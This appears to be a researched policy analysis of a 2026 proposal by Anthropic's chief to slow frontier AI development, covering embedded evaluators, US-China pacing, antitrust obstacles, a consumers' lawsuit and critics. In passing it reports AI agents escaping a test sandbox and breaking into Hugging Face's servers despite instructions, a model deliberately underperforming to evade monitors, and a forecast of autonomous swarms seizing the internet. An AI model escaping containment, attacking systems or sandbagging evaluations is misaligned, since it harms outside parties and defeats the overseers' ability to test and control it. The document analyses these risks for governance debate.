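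Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023. Nobody could say what to do with the extra time, because the models of the day could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compared studying their alignment to trying to learn about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He called today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. He believed that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

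This argument is convincing for laboratory work. Anthropic, for example, learned a good deal from replaying the Mythos 5 incident, which it couldn't have done in 2023 because no model then could have carried out the original attack. The argument is weaker for institutions. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published about a week after the staff letter, agrees that time is worth more once models are smarter, but it also lists benefits of starting early, such as setting a precedent and giving regulators practice. The arrangements for outside evaluators that Amodei wanted in 2026 could have been worked out on weaker models. In June he cited the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He used it to explain why early laws might have missed their target, but it is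 also a reason to start early.

### The botnet forecast

Amodei warned that in six to twelve months a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent ...". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely, usually without their owners noticing. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. For comparison, US officials put the cost of NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017, at about $10 billion.

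Amodei based his argument on the July attack and the speed at which models were improving. Some of the evidence supports him. OpenAI's agents had spread through Hugging Face's servers within hours, and Astra, which came later, may have been capable of even more dangerous hacking.

However, the agents attacked few targets, and Hugging Face locked them out within days. They could act only while OpenAI's computers were running their model. To survive a shutdown, a botnet would need stolen copies of the model or simpler malicious software that spread by itself. The agents also ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. When OpenAI repeated the test with those safeguards, such break-ins were much rarer. The forecast depends on a future swarm being as misaligned as July's, which seems less certain than the growth in capability.

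Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, calls the forecast the essay's testable claim and expects to know the answer within the year. The period Amodei named runs from mid-March to mid-September 2027. But he wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of this, so a year without such an incident would not prove him wrong. Safeguards might have held, or the swarms capable of it might not have misbehaved. A botnet that criminals built with AI would not prove him right, because he was describing agents that act on their own. Researchers could test the claim better by releasing a swarm into a sealed copy of many organisations' networks and measuring how far it spread and how much of it remained after defenders responded.

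The forecast period had not yet begun in early December 2026. None of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had published by mid-October involved such a botnet, but nearly all of them happened before the essay, so they are little evidence for or against the forecast.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. The first requires each frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other companies. The access is permanent, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

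The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how training affects a model's alignment. METR's August agreement with OpenAI excluded that last task and covered only a period that OpenAI chose. Parekh reports that the evaluators at Anthropic get desks, badges and company laptops. They may publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Anthropic can cut material for security, legal or commercial reasons, or to protect other parties' confidential information, but the evaluators may say publicly when a cut mattered.

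Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes this as the most important admission in Amodei's essay.

He compared the evaluators to bank supervisors. American regulators station examiners at the largest banks, where they can read internal records and question staff, so they don't have to rely on what the banks publish. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that these examiners are there only because the government requires it, and that the threat of heavy fines makes their work effective. Anthropic can withdraw its invitation to the evaluators. Karpf thinks the arrangement is more like Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

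Bank examiners generally keep their findings confidential, but their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. Amodei's evaluators can publish their findings but can't order changes, so their main sanction is public embarrassment. That should work better on companies that advertise their safety.

Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking, while those on similar salaries would probably depend on Anthropic's own funders. But industry funding need not prevent independent evaluation. American banks fund one of their main supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, through compulsory fees that they cannot withhold after a bad report. A law could fund AI evaluators in the same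 way. Karpf's objections therefore apply mostly to the voluntary version, the only one Anthropic could introduce by itself. By late November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

### Coordination among democracies

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Governments would have to help, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors and a pact to delay better products could look like a cartel. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the government to mediate and to waive the antitrust rules for this purpose. He also wants voluntary standards at first, followed by regulation that covers every American frontier lab, so that none loses business by being careful.

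Amodei prefers a "checkpoint" tied to what a model can do. For example, if a model can break out of commonly used sandboxes, its developer would have to get certain alignment properties certified before shipping it. He thinks limits on the inputs to AI progress, such as computing power for training or the use of AI in a company's own research, are easier to game. OpenAI's experience in August partly supports his view, because other models took up most of the computing power that it withdrew from Astra's class.

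But somebody would have to certify that models are aligned, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. A model that is good enough at hacking to need certification may also be able to cheat its way through the tests.

If "shipping" means public release, the checkpoint would also come too late to prevent the kind of accident that prompted the essay. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI was not planning to release. A checkpoint would have to apply before a company uses a model internally, when outsiders can see much less. The embedded evaluators could help, which may be why Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment to pace.

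### Coordination with China

The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, in practice mainly China. Parekh lists four agreements that Amodei discusses, from easiest to hardest. He thinks a ban on using AI for biological weapons is feasible. A global standards body could test models before release, but it would be hard to give it the power to enforce its standards. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is just about possible, and a full pause is unlikely soon.

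Amodei models the speed limit on SALT, the arms control talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers in the 1970s. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. Satellites can also spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are running existing models for customers or training a new one. Inspectors would need access to the building or trusted devices attached to the machines. The AI Futures Project suggests developing network taps for this purpose, but warns that an agreement between states needs more tamper-resistant equipment than a domestic rule does, because governments have more ways of tampering than companies do.

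Amodei's other demands make an agreement harder to reach. In the same essay he urged the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or using them remotely in other countries. China's commerce ministry reacted with hostility (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The restrictions could give China a reason to bargain, but they also make it easier for Beijing to see a proposed speed limit as another way to hold China back. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended a more modest start, in which the two governments would use their September talks to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and to share research.

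### How much time the American lead allows

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei concedes that without China's cooperation, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He fears that if they slow by more, China will take the lead and be able to "militarily dominate democracies".

Some simple arithmetic, which is not Amodei's own, shows how tight this limit is. Suppose American labs are L months ahead and cut their work to a fraction s of its former pace, while Chinese labs go on advancing as fast as the Americans used to. Each month the gap shrinks by 1 − s months. The Chinese labs draw level after

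L / (1 − s) months.

In each of those months the Americans also fall 1 − s months behind where they would otherwise have been. By the time their rivals catch up, the total delay is (1 − s) × L / (1 − s) = L, whatever the value of s. With a lead of six months, the results are:

| American pace (s) | Months until rivals draw level | Delay gained by then, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a complete halt) | 6 | 6 |
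| 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 6 |

A gentler slowdown uses up the same six months over a longer period, so it is less useful against a near-term danger. If American labs at full speed would take six months to produce a swarm capable of taking over the internet, at half speed they would take twelve, and people would have the whole six extra months to prepare. At nine-tenths speed, the delay would be about 20 days.

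In August, the AI Futures Project estimated the American lead at about four to eight months. On that estimate, a slowdown by the democracies alone would gain about four to eight months, well short of Amodei's "extra year or two".

The least realistic assumption is that Chinese labs would maintain their speed if the Americans slowed. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered, so the forecasters estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American work stopped completely. With a six-month lead, Chinese labs would therefore advance at about half the old American pace on their own. If the other half of their speed rose and fell with American progress, the gap would close half as fast and the delay would double to 2L, again whatever the value of s. The delay would then be twelve months,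 the bottom of Amodei's range. To reach two years, the United States would need a lead twice as long, or Chinese labs would have to be half as fast on their own. The export controls in his plan are meant to help with both.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could provide more time without sacrificing the American lead. If only the democracies slow down, this is hard to reconcile with the limit he concedes, because slowing down shortens their lead. His claim could still hold if China also slowed down, or if tighter controls lengthened the lead as fast as pacing shortened it.

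The AI Futures Project considers American labs far from secure against hackers working for a state, so China might steal a new model soon after an American company built it, which would erase any American lead. Slowing down while improving security could therefore leave the United States further ahead than racing would.

It is also doubtful whether a single number can describe the lead. Bauschard points out that one country may have better models while the other has more robots and uses AI in more factories, and that a new release can change which country's models are ahead within a month. *America First* questions whether China could overtake the United States at all, because it regards the United States as the only country able to produce a frontier model. If Chinese labs could only follow, the United States could slow down as much as it liked without losing first place. Anthropic has described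 the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thought by November that the American advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

### Other designs for pacing

An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, also starts from tests of what a model can do. If a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and development. The other developers are told and pause related work too, and nobody resumes until adequate precautions are in place. Under Amodei's checkpoints, as Parekh describes them, only the model that fails is delayed, and its developer could meanwhile train the next one.

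The AI Futures Project proposes that the US government begin with rules that are easy to enforce, possibly including a temporary pause. One option limits how companies may divide their computing power. At least 70% would serve outside customers and at least 25% would go to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The companies could still earn money from their existing models. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the companies would have to publish nearly all the research done with the safety share. A company that secretly used that share to improve its models would therefore be paying for research that its rivals could use. The group credits Hubinger with inspiring this part. It would start the safety share at about 5%, a level at which cheating would do little harm, and raise it once the rules worked.

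Another option is to limit which models may help with AI research, for instance to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. A new model could then not immediately help build its successor or secretly shape the successor's goals. The rule has the most effect if recursive self-improvement is fast. People who doubt that it will be fast can readily accept the rule, because they would expect it to change little. Anthropic adopted a much weaker version in November, with a wait of 14 days. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks this would still do something to prevent a runaway loop.

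For the long term, the forecasters prefer a limit on risk. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government would require it to stay below a threshold such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could then go faster by making its systems safer, whereas a limit on computing power slows safe and dangerous work equally.

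That example limit is still alarmingly high. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the combined risk would reach about 40% after 17 months, since 0.99^51 ≈ 0.60. The group suggests such a high limit because it thinks that going at full speed could carry a 75% risk. Regulators would also depend on the judgement of assessors, whom companies could lobby and a hostile government could turn against a firm it disliked. The share of a company's chips that serve customers is much harder to fudge.

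At the end of November, Altman and Brockman instead proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Reece says Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's leaders worry more about how far it gets ahead of people. A company could obey a limit on the speed of development and still build something beyond anyone's control a few years later. A limit on intelligence relative to people would prevent that only if someone could measure how much smarter than people a system was.

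Some researchers want development to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, had already drafted a treaty to stop development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China jointly lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs and banning dangerous research. Under the agreement, people could keep using today's safe systems.

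Such a treaty would bind China too, so the delay could last longer than the American lead. The AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could delay AI development by years or even decades, compared with about one year if the United States acted alone. But chips that nobody may use for training could pile up while an agreement lasted, and if it then collapsed, AI could advance faster than it would have without one.

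## What the other company heads agreed to

The "joint call" to slow down was a series of separate posts on X. No other company head signed Amodei's essay, and the heads never issued a joint text. Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. on 12 September. Elon Musk shared it an hour later, adding, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct, but wrote that "the details need working through". (All times are US Eastern, as given by Berkowitz.)

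The number of companies depends on when reporters counted. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) listed three that afternoon, before Hassabis had posted. Axios listed four by the next morning. Reuters listed five in its account of the ten days, which was published on 19 September and included Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted on 13 September.

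The posts were separate, but three of the labs were already in contact. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

| Who | What he endorsed | What he committed his company to |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Slower growth in capabilities, under a three-step plan | Outside evaluators inside the company |
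| Musk, SpaceXAI | The essay, in three words | Nothing |
| Altman, OpenAI | Pacing, and federal safety standards | Outside evaluators; no share offering in 2026 |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay's direction | Nothing |
| Nadella, Microsoft | "Deliberate pacing" and outside evaluators | Nothing on pace |

None of the five specified a speed, a date or a limit on computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI did promise to admit evaluators, which each company can do without its rivals.

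### Musk, Altman and Hassabis

Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and announced xAI less than four months later. In the summer of 2026 he suggested to the Economist that the heads of the major labs should meet, and that rivals should get a week or two to test each other's new models. His reason, quoted in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), was that competitors "have an incentive to keep the others honest". They also have an incentive to find faults that delay a rival's launch. Fortune reported in a 15 September headline that Musk was living in a trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet. xAI would gain ground if the other labs slowed down while it kept building.

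Altman's agreement was less surprising. Days before the essay, Lehane had written that OpenAI would promote international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, ABC News reported. But his idea of pacing was weaker than Amodei's. He said progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because safeguards such as monitoring have significant costs. By that definition, a company is pacing whenever it puts money or computing power into safety instead of a stronger model. OpenAI was already doing this, so Altman could agree to pace without accepting any new limit.

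His decision not to list OpenAI's shares in 2026 was more concrete. He announced it in an interview recorded on Friday 11 September, so he had decided before Amodei's essay came out. His argument that safety work is easier in a private company has some merit, since shareholders in a listed one can sell as soon as a launch is delayed. The decision also had a financial cost, because a share sale would have raised money for computing contracts that OpenAI's own finance chief doubted it could pay for. But a company with such doubts may have other reasons to keep its accounts private a little longer. The promise covered less than four months and did not require OpenAI to train anything more slowly.

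Hassabis is Google DeepMind's chair, although Reuters and a photo caption in Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) call him its chief executive. A chair does not usually run a company day to day, so his post is a slightly weaker sign of what Google will do.

Earlier in the year Hassabis had proposed a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American stockbrokers fund to regulate themselves. The new body would design and run tests relevant to national security. He thought AI companies would probably have to fund it so that it could afford skilled staff and enough computing power. Google could easily pay, and because most of its income comes from advertising, it would have less to lose from a slowdown than Anthropic or OpenAI.

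### Microsoft

Nadella wrote that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it helps humanity and stays under human control. He welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators. But he objected to letting a few labs lead the effort, which he said "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities".

That objection also suits Microsoft's business. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that Nadella wants open and closed models to coexist, and businesses to have a choice of models and keep control of their own knowledge. The site argues that Microsoft hopes to sell the permissions, logs and off switches that banks and hospitals will need before they deploy agents. A pact among the leading labs could leave Microsoft dependent on rules its suppliers wrote.

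On 14 September Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its in-house models. The draft bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. Because these rules cover how models behave, a company could follow all of them without slowing development.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Herrera that coordination would mean disclosing to third parties how capable each company's models are. On 18 September he said on CNBC that the industry's change of mind was responsible and not self-interested. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, reports that Suleyman listed Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, among those who had come to share this view. Zuckerberg had publicly rejected a coordinated slowdown that same week.

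Constantin writes that Microsoft never publicly accepted Amodei's proposal to coordinate. Reuters can still count Microsoft among the companies that wanted slower development, but Nadella did not back a deal between the leading labs.

### Meta, Nvidia and the developers of open models

Zuckerberg argued that labs don't need an agreement to be careful. He wrote on X that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to go no faster than safe training allows. He pointed to the "significant liability" a company faces if its models cause harm. Meta had itself held back its Muse model for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). But Meta's chief scientist had signed the staff letter in July, which described intense pressure not to slow down alone.

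Liability works well for harm that a victim can trace and a company can afford to pay for. It is a weaker restraint on an accident large enough to bankrupt the company, because any damage beyond that point costs the owners nothing. Customers also can't do much about a risk that arises before a product exists, as it did in the Hugging Face attack.

Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, went further and said, "we don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations". He thinks each company should take its time until it is confident the market will like its product. But *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes him as saying that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Nvidia sells most of the chips the labs use to train their models, so a real slowdown would probably reduce its sales.

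Berkowitz's timeline of 12 September includes no company that mainly publishes open models, which anyone can download and run. A safety check before release would burden such companies most, because they can't withdraw a model once people have copied it. Nadella spoke in favour of open models, but his company is not mainly known for making them.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Amodei wanted the US government to grant a "narrow" antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Two carmakers that agree with each other to delay new models may break this law, even if both cars have faulty brakes, although each could legally decide to delay on its own.

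Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means automatically, without considering the justification. In June, Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pact to stop developing and releasing models looks very much like a limit on output.

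He compares several versions of the coordinated pausing scheme, in which labs stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. If each signs a contract with the same outside auditor, who can order a pause, the labs have a better defence than if they had signed with each other, but one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's product. A formal pact among the labs carries the greatest legal risk. Felstead notes that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

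Safety may be a weak legal defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under that law, judges assume that competition is good for the public, and only Congress can make exceptions for particular industries. The labs could reply that an escaped AI system might harm everyone, while a bad bridge harms the people who use it. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with them for this reason, but few company lawyers would want to risk a trial on it.

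The uncertainty already discourages cooperation far less ambitious than a pause. Just Security describes in-house lawyers who can't readily authorise researchers to contact counterparts at other labs about a security problem. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics relays a suggestion that antitrust concerns may keep labs from sharing unreleased ones. Musk's idea of letting rivals review models before launch would face the same difficulty.

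### The consumers' suit

On 18 September, six days after the posts, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this makes subscriptions worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for a jury trial, triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

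Stan reports that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or inside witnesses and rely on public statements and press reports. They allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say Amodei's essay was the offer, the replies were the acceptance, and Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work was the confirmation. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Altman had said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting its safety work, and the plaintiffs present this as proof of intent.

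The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an exemption. They accuse the companies of taking a "shortcut" in order to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). This is similar to Zuckerberg's argument. Neither Meta nor Microsoft is a defendant.

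The posts give the suit little evidence of an agreement. "Dario is right" expresses an opinion, and a person can share a competitor's opinion without promising the competitor anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough on its own. Musk and Hassabis committed their companies to nothing, so the case against them looks especially weak. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it concerns actual contact between three of the companies, though its value depends on what they discussed. Sharing methods for monitoring agents would be much easier to defend than comparing launch dates.

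The plaintiffs would also have to show what they lost. They argue that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" under the alleged deal, which closely resembles Altman's own description of pacing. But a court would have to estimate the value of improvements that nobody made. If it decided that ten million subscribers had each lost $1 a month for a year, the damages would be $120 million, or $360 million once tripled. The defendants could afford that, and a court order against future coordination would matter more.

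The four companies did not immediately comment. The press does not seem to have reported a ruling by early December, and antitrust class actions often take years. Any concrete step the labs take together could give the plaintiffs better evidence than they had in September.

### Ways to make coordination lawful

By mid-September senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies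 had approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption", which goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. "Moat-digging" means protecting established companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

Antitrust specialists also mostly opposed an exemption, though many saw a need for some help. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow new capabilities. Most preferred guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards, and another doubted that agencies have the expertise to weigh safety against competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that the labs already have more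 room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

The options differ in whom they would stop from suing.

| Option | Who would have to act | Protection against a suit like *Buist* |
|---|---|---|
| A letter approving a specific plan | Justice Department or FTC | Little, since it states only that agency's view |
| New guidelines on cooperation between competitors | Justice Department and FTC | Little, though judges may find them persuasive |
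| An exemption for defined safety work | Congress | Good, for whatever the exemption covers |
| A law requiring labs to stop at set danger thresholds | Congress | Good, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The two agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines before the summer, and Felstead hoped the guidelines would describe when a pause could qualify for the rule of reason. That would help companies that mainly worry about the federal government, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who could still sue.

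Felstead says a legal duty to stop would be the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term. The labs would not have to agree with each other. Meta would also have to obey it, whereas a voluntary pact would leave Zuckerberg free to carry on.

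## The case against the warnings and the slowdown

The critics of September's warnings disagree with one another as well as with Amodei. Some think the danger is largely imaginary, others think it is so great that slowing down is not nearly enough, and several accuse the companies of bad faith.

### From a break-in to extinction

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Unlike them, he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blames the break-ins on poor engineering, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed OpenAI's management for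 the Hugging Face attack.

LeCun is largely right that better configuration and safeguards could have prevented these incidents. But OpenAI had told its agents not to cheat, so they were not doing what it had asked. Flaws in the sandbox explain how the agents got out but not why they then attacked another company. A sandbox is also software, so agents get harder to contain as they get better at hacking.

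In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, questions the last step of the argument, from hostile superintelligence to human extinction. He argues that such a system would need some way to kill every human being, and says he has never seen anyone work out how with any sophistication. He also does not believe that machines are trying to take over, and expects superintelligence only eventually. He considers Coxon a good witness to what people at the labs think, but doubts that their technical knowledge means they understand how wars work.

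In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026), the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro similarly argues that evidence that AI could cause a cyberattack does not establish the probability of human extinction. Davila Montenegro wants forecasters to justify each step in between, such as the collapse of institutions, and warns against simply multiplying guesses, because the uncertainties may be linked.

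The estimated risk depends heavily on how closely the steps are linked. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to each of four steps: AI acquires the dangerous abilities, gets loose, defeats all safeguards, and then kills everyone. If the steps are independent, the chance of all four happening is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If they are so closely linked that the first brings all the others with it, the chance is 50%.

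People who fear superintelligence often answer demands for a detailed scenario by saying that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without predicting a single move. That is a fair reply, but the rules of chess guarantee that a winning position exists, whereas Marcus doubts that intelligence would be enough to kill everyone. The summer's incidents are strong evidence for an early step in the argument, that agents will pursue a goal by forbidden means, but they provide very little evidence about whether intelligence would be enough to kill everyone, which is the last step.

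### Hype and regulatory capture

Critics also argue that the warnings benefit the companies that issue them, for example by attracting money. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning criticism that advertises a technology by exaggerating its power. Marcus thinks that whenever someone warns that AI will kill us all, venture capitalists invest billions more.

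LeCun believes the opposite, and called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both could be partly right, since power that frightens voters may attract investors. But AI also became far more capable and profitable to sell over the same years, so the warnings may not have caused the rise in investment. Marcus accepts that at least some of the companies believe what they say.

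The other version is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the regulation meant to restrain it, for example by obtaining rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar and now co-chairs his council of science advisers, has made this charge for over a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

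On the night of 12 September, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. "If you don't," he concluded, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted by Berkowitz). Two days later, when Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", Sacks told Bloomberg that safety was a company's basic duty, and that the labs seemed to be using it to bargain for exemptions from antitrust law or liability. He also said he would accept audits by truly independent auditors, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Coxon did brief a newspaper in advance, but that is normal for someone who wants publicity and does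 not show that anyone else was behind the resignation.

Sacks is right that a company needs no waiver to slow down on its own. Stan notes that even the subscribers who sued four labs for allegedly agreeing to slow down together do not claim the safety concerns are fake.

Sacks wants product liability instead of an approval regime, so that companies pay for the harm their products do. The European Union will soon partly test this approach, because its strict liability rules take effect on 9 December, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under these rules, victims don't have to prove that the company was careless. The conservative columnist Erick Erickson, in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), finds it telling that Amodei's essay never mentions product liability. He argues that audits cost large and small companies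 similar amounts, while liability grows with the harm a product does. A $5 million audit would cost Anthropic 0.03% of its revenue for the first half of 2026, but it would cost a start-up that earned $20 million a quarter of its revenue.

Erickson also alleges that the groups that first spread Coxon's post share funders with Anthropic. Shared funders are weak evidence of a plan, since people who fear AI tend to fund both safety research and campaigns about AI. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's model, Claude, had assembled the case and written nearly all of the column.

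Investors have made a broader version of the charge. In August, on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Gavin Baker cited people he trusted as saying that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Fortune (2026) reports that Baker saw this as part of a vision in which Anthropic and the government alone decide who may use very powerful AI. Baker's account is second-hand, and Amodei responded to it publicly. Sacks has also mocked Anthropic's plans as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

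In October, Sacks objected more specifically to a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would class a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

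Some rough arithmetic supports him on the threshold. Suppose one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Ten thousand of them reach 10²⁵ in

10²⁵ / (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The more than 100,000 chips on which OpenAI trained Astra would need at most three days at that speed. A fixed threshold therefore covers more small companies every year as computing gets cheaper. Lawmakers could solve this by raising it regularly.

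The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, says in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that Sacks has extensive AI investments and has steered policy to benefit the industry. That doesn't refute his argument, any more than Anthropic's share offering refutes Amodei's.

### What would test the charge of capture

If the companies are issuing warnings to win favourable rules, they will not slow down unless their rivals have to as well. But companies that are sincerely afraid would do the same, because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Sacks's dare therefore can't show whether a lab that refuses it is cynical or frightened.

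Other behaviour would distinguish the two better.

| What could happen | If the aim is to shut out rivals | If the fear is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| A lab refuses to slow down alone | Expected | Also expected |
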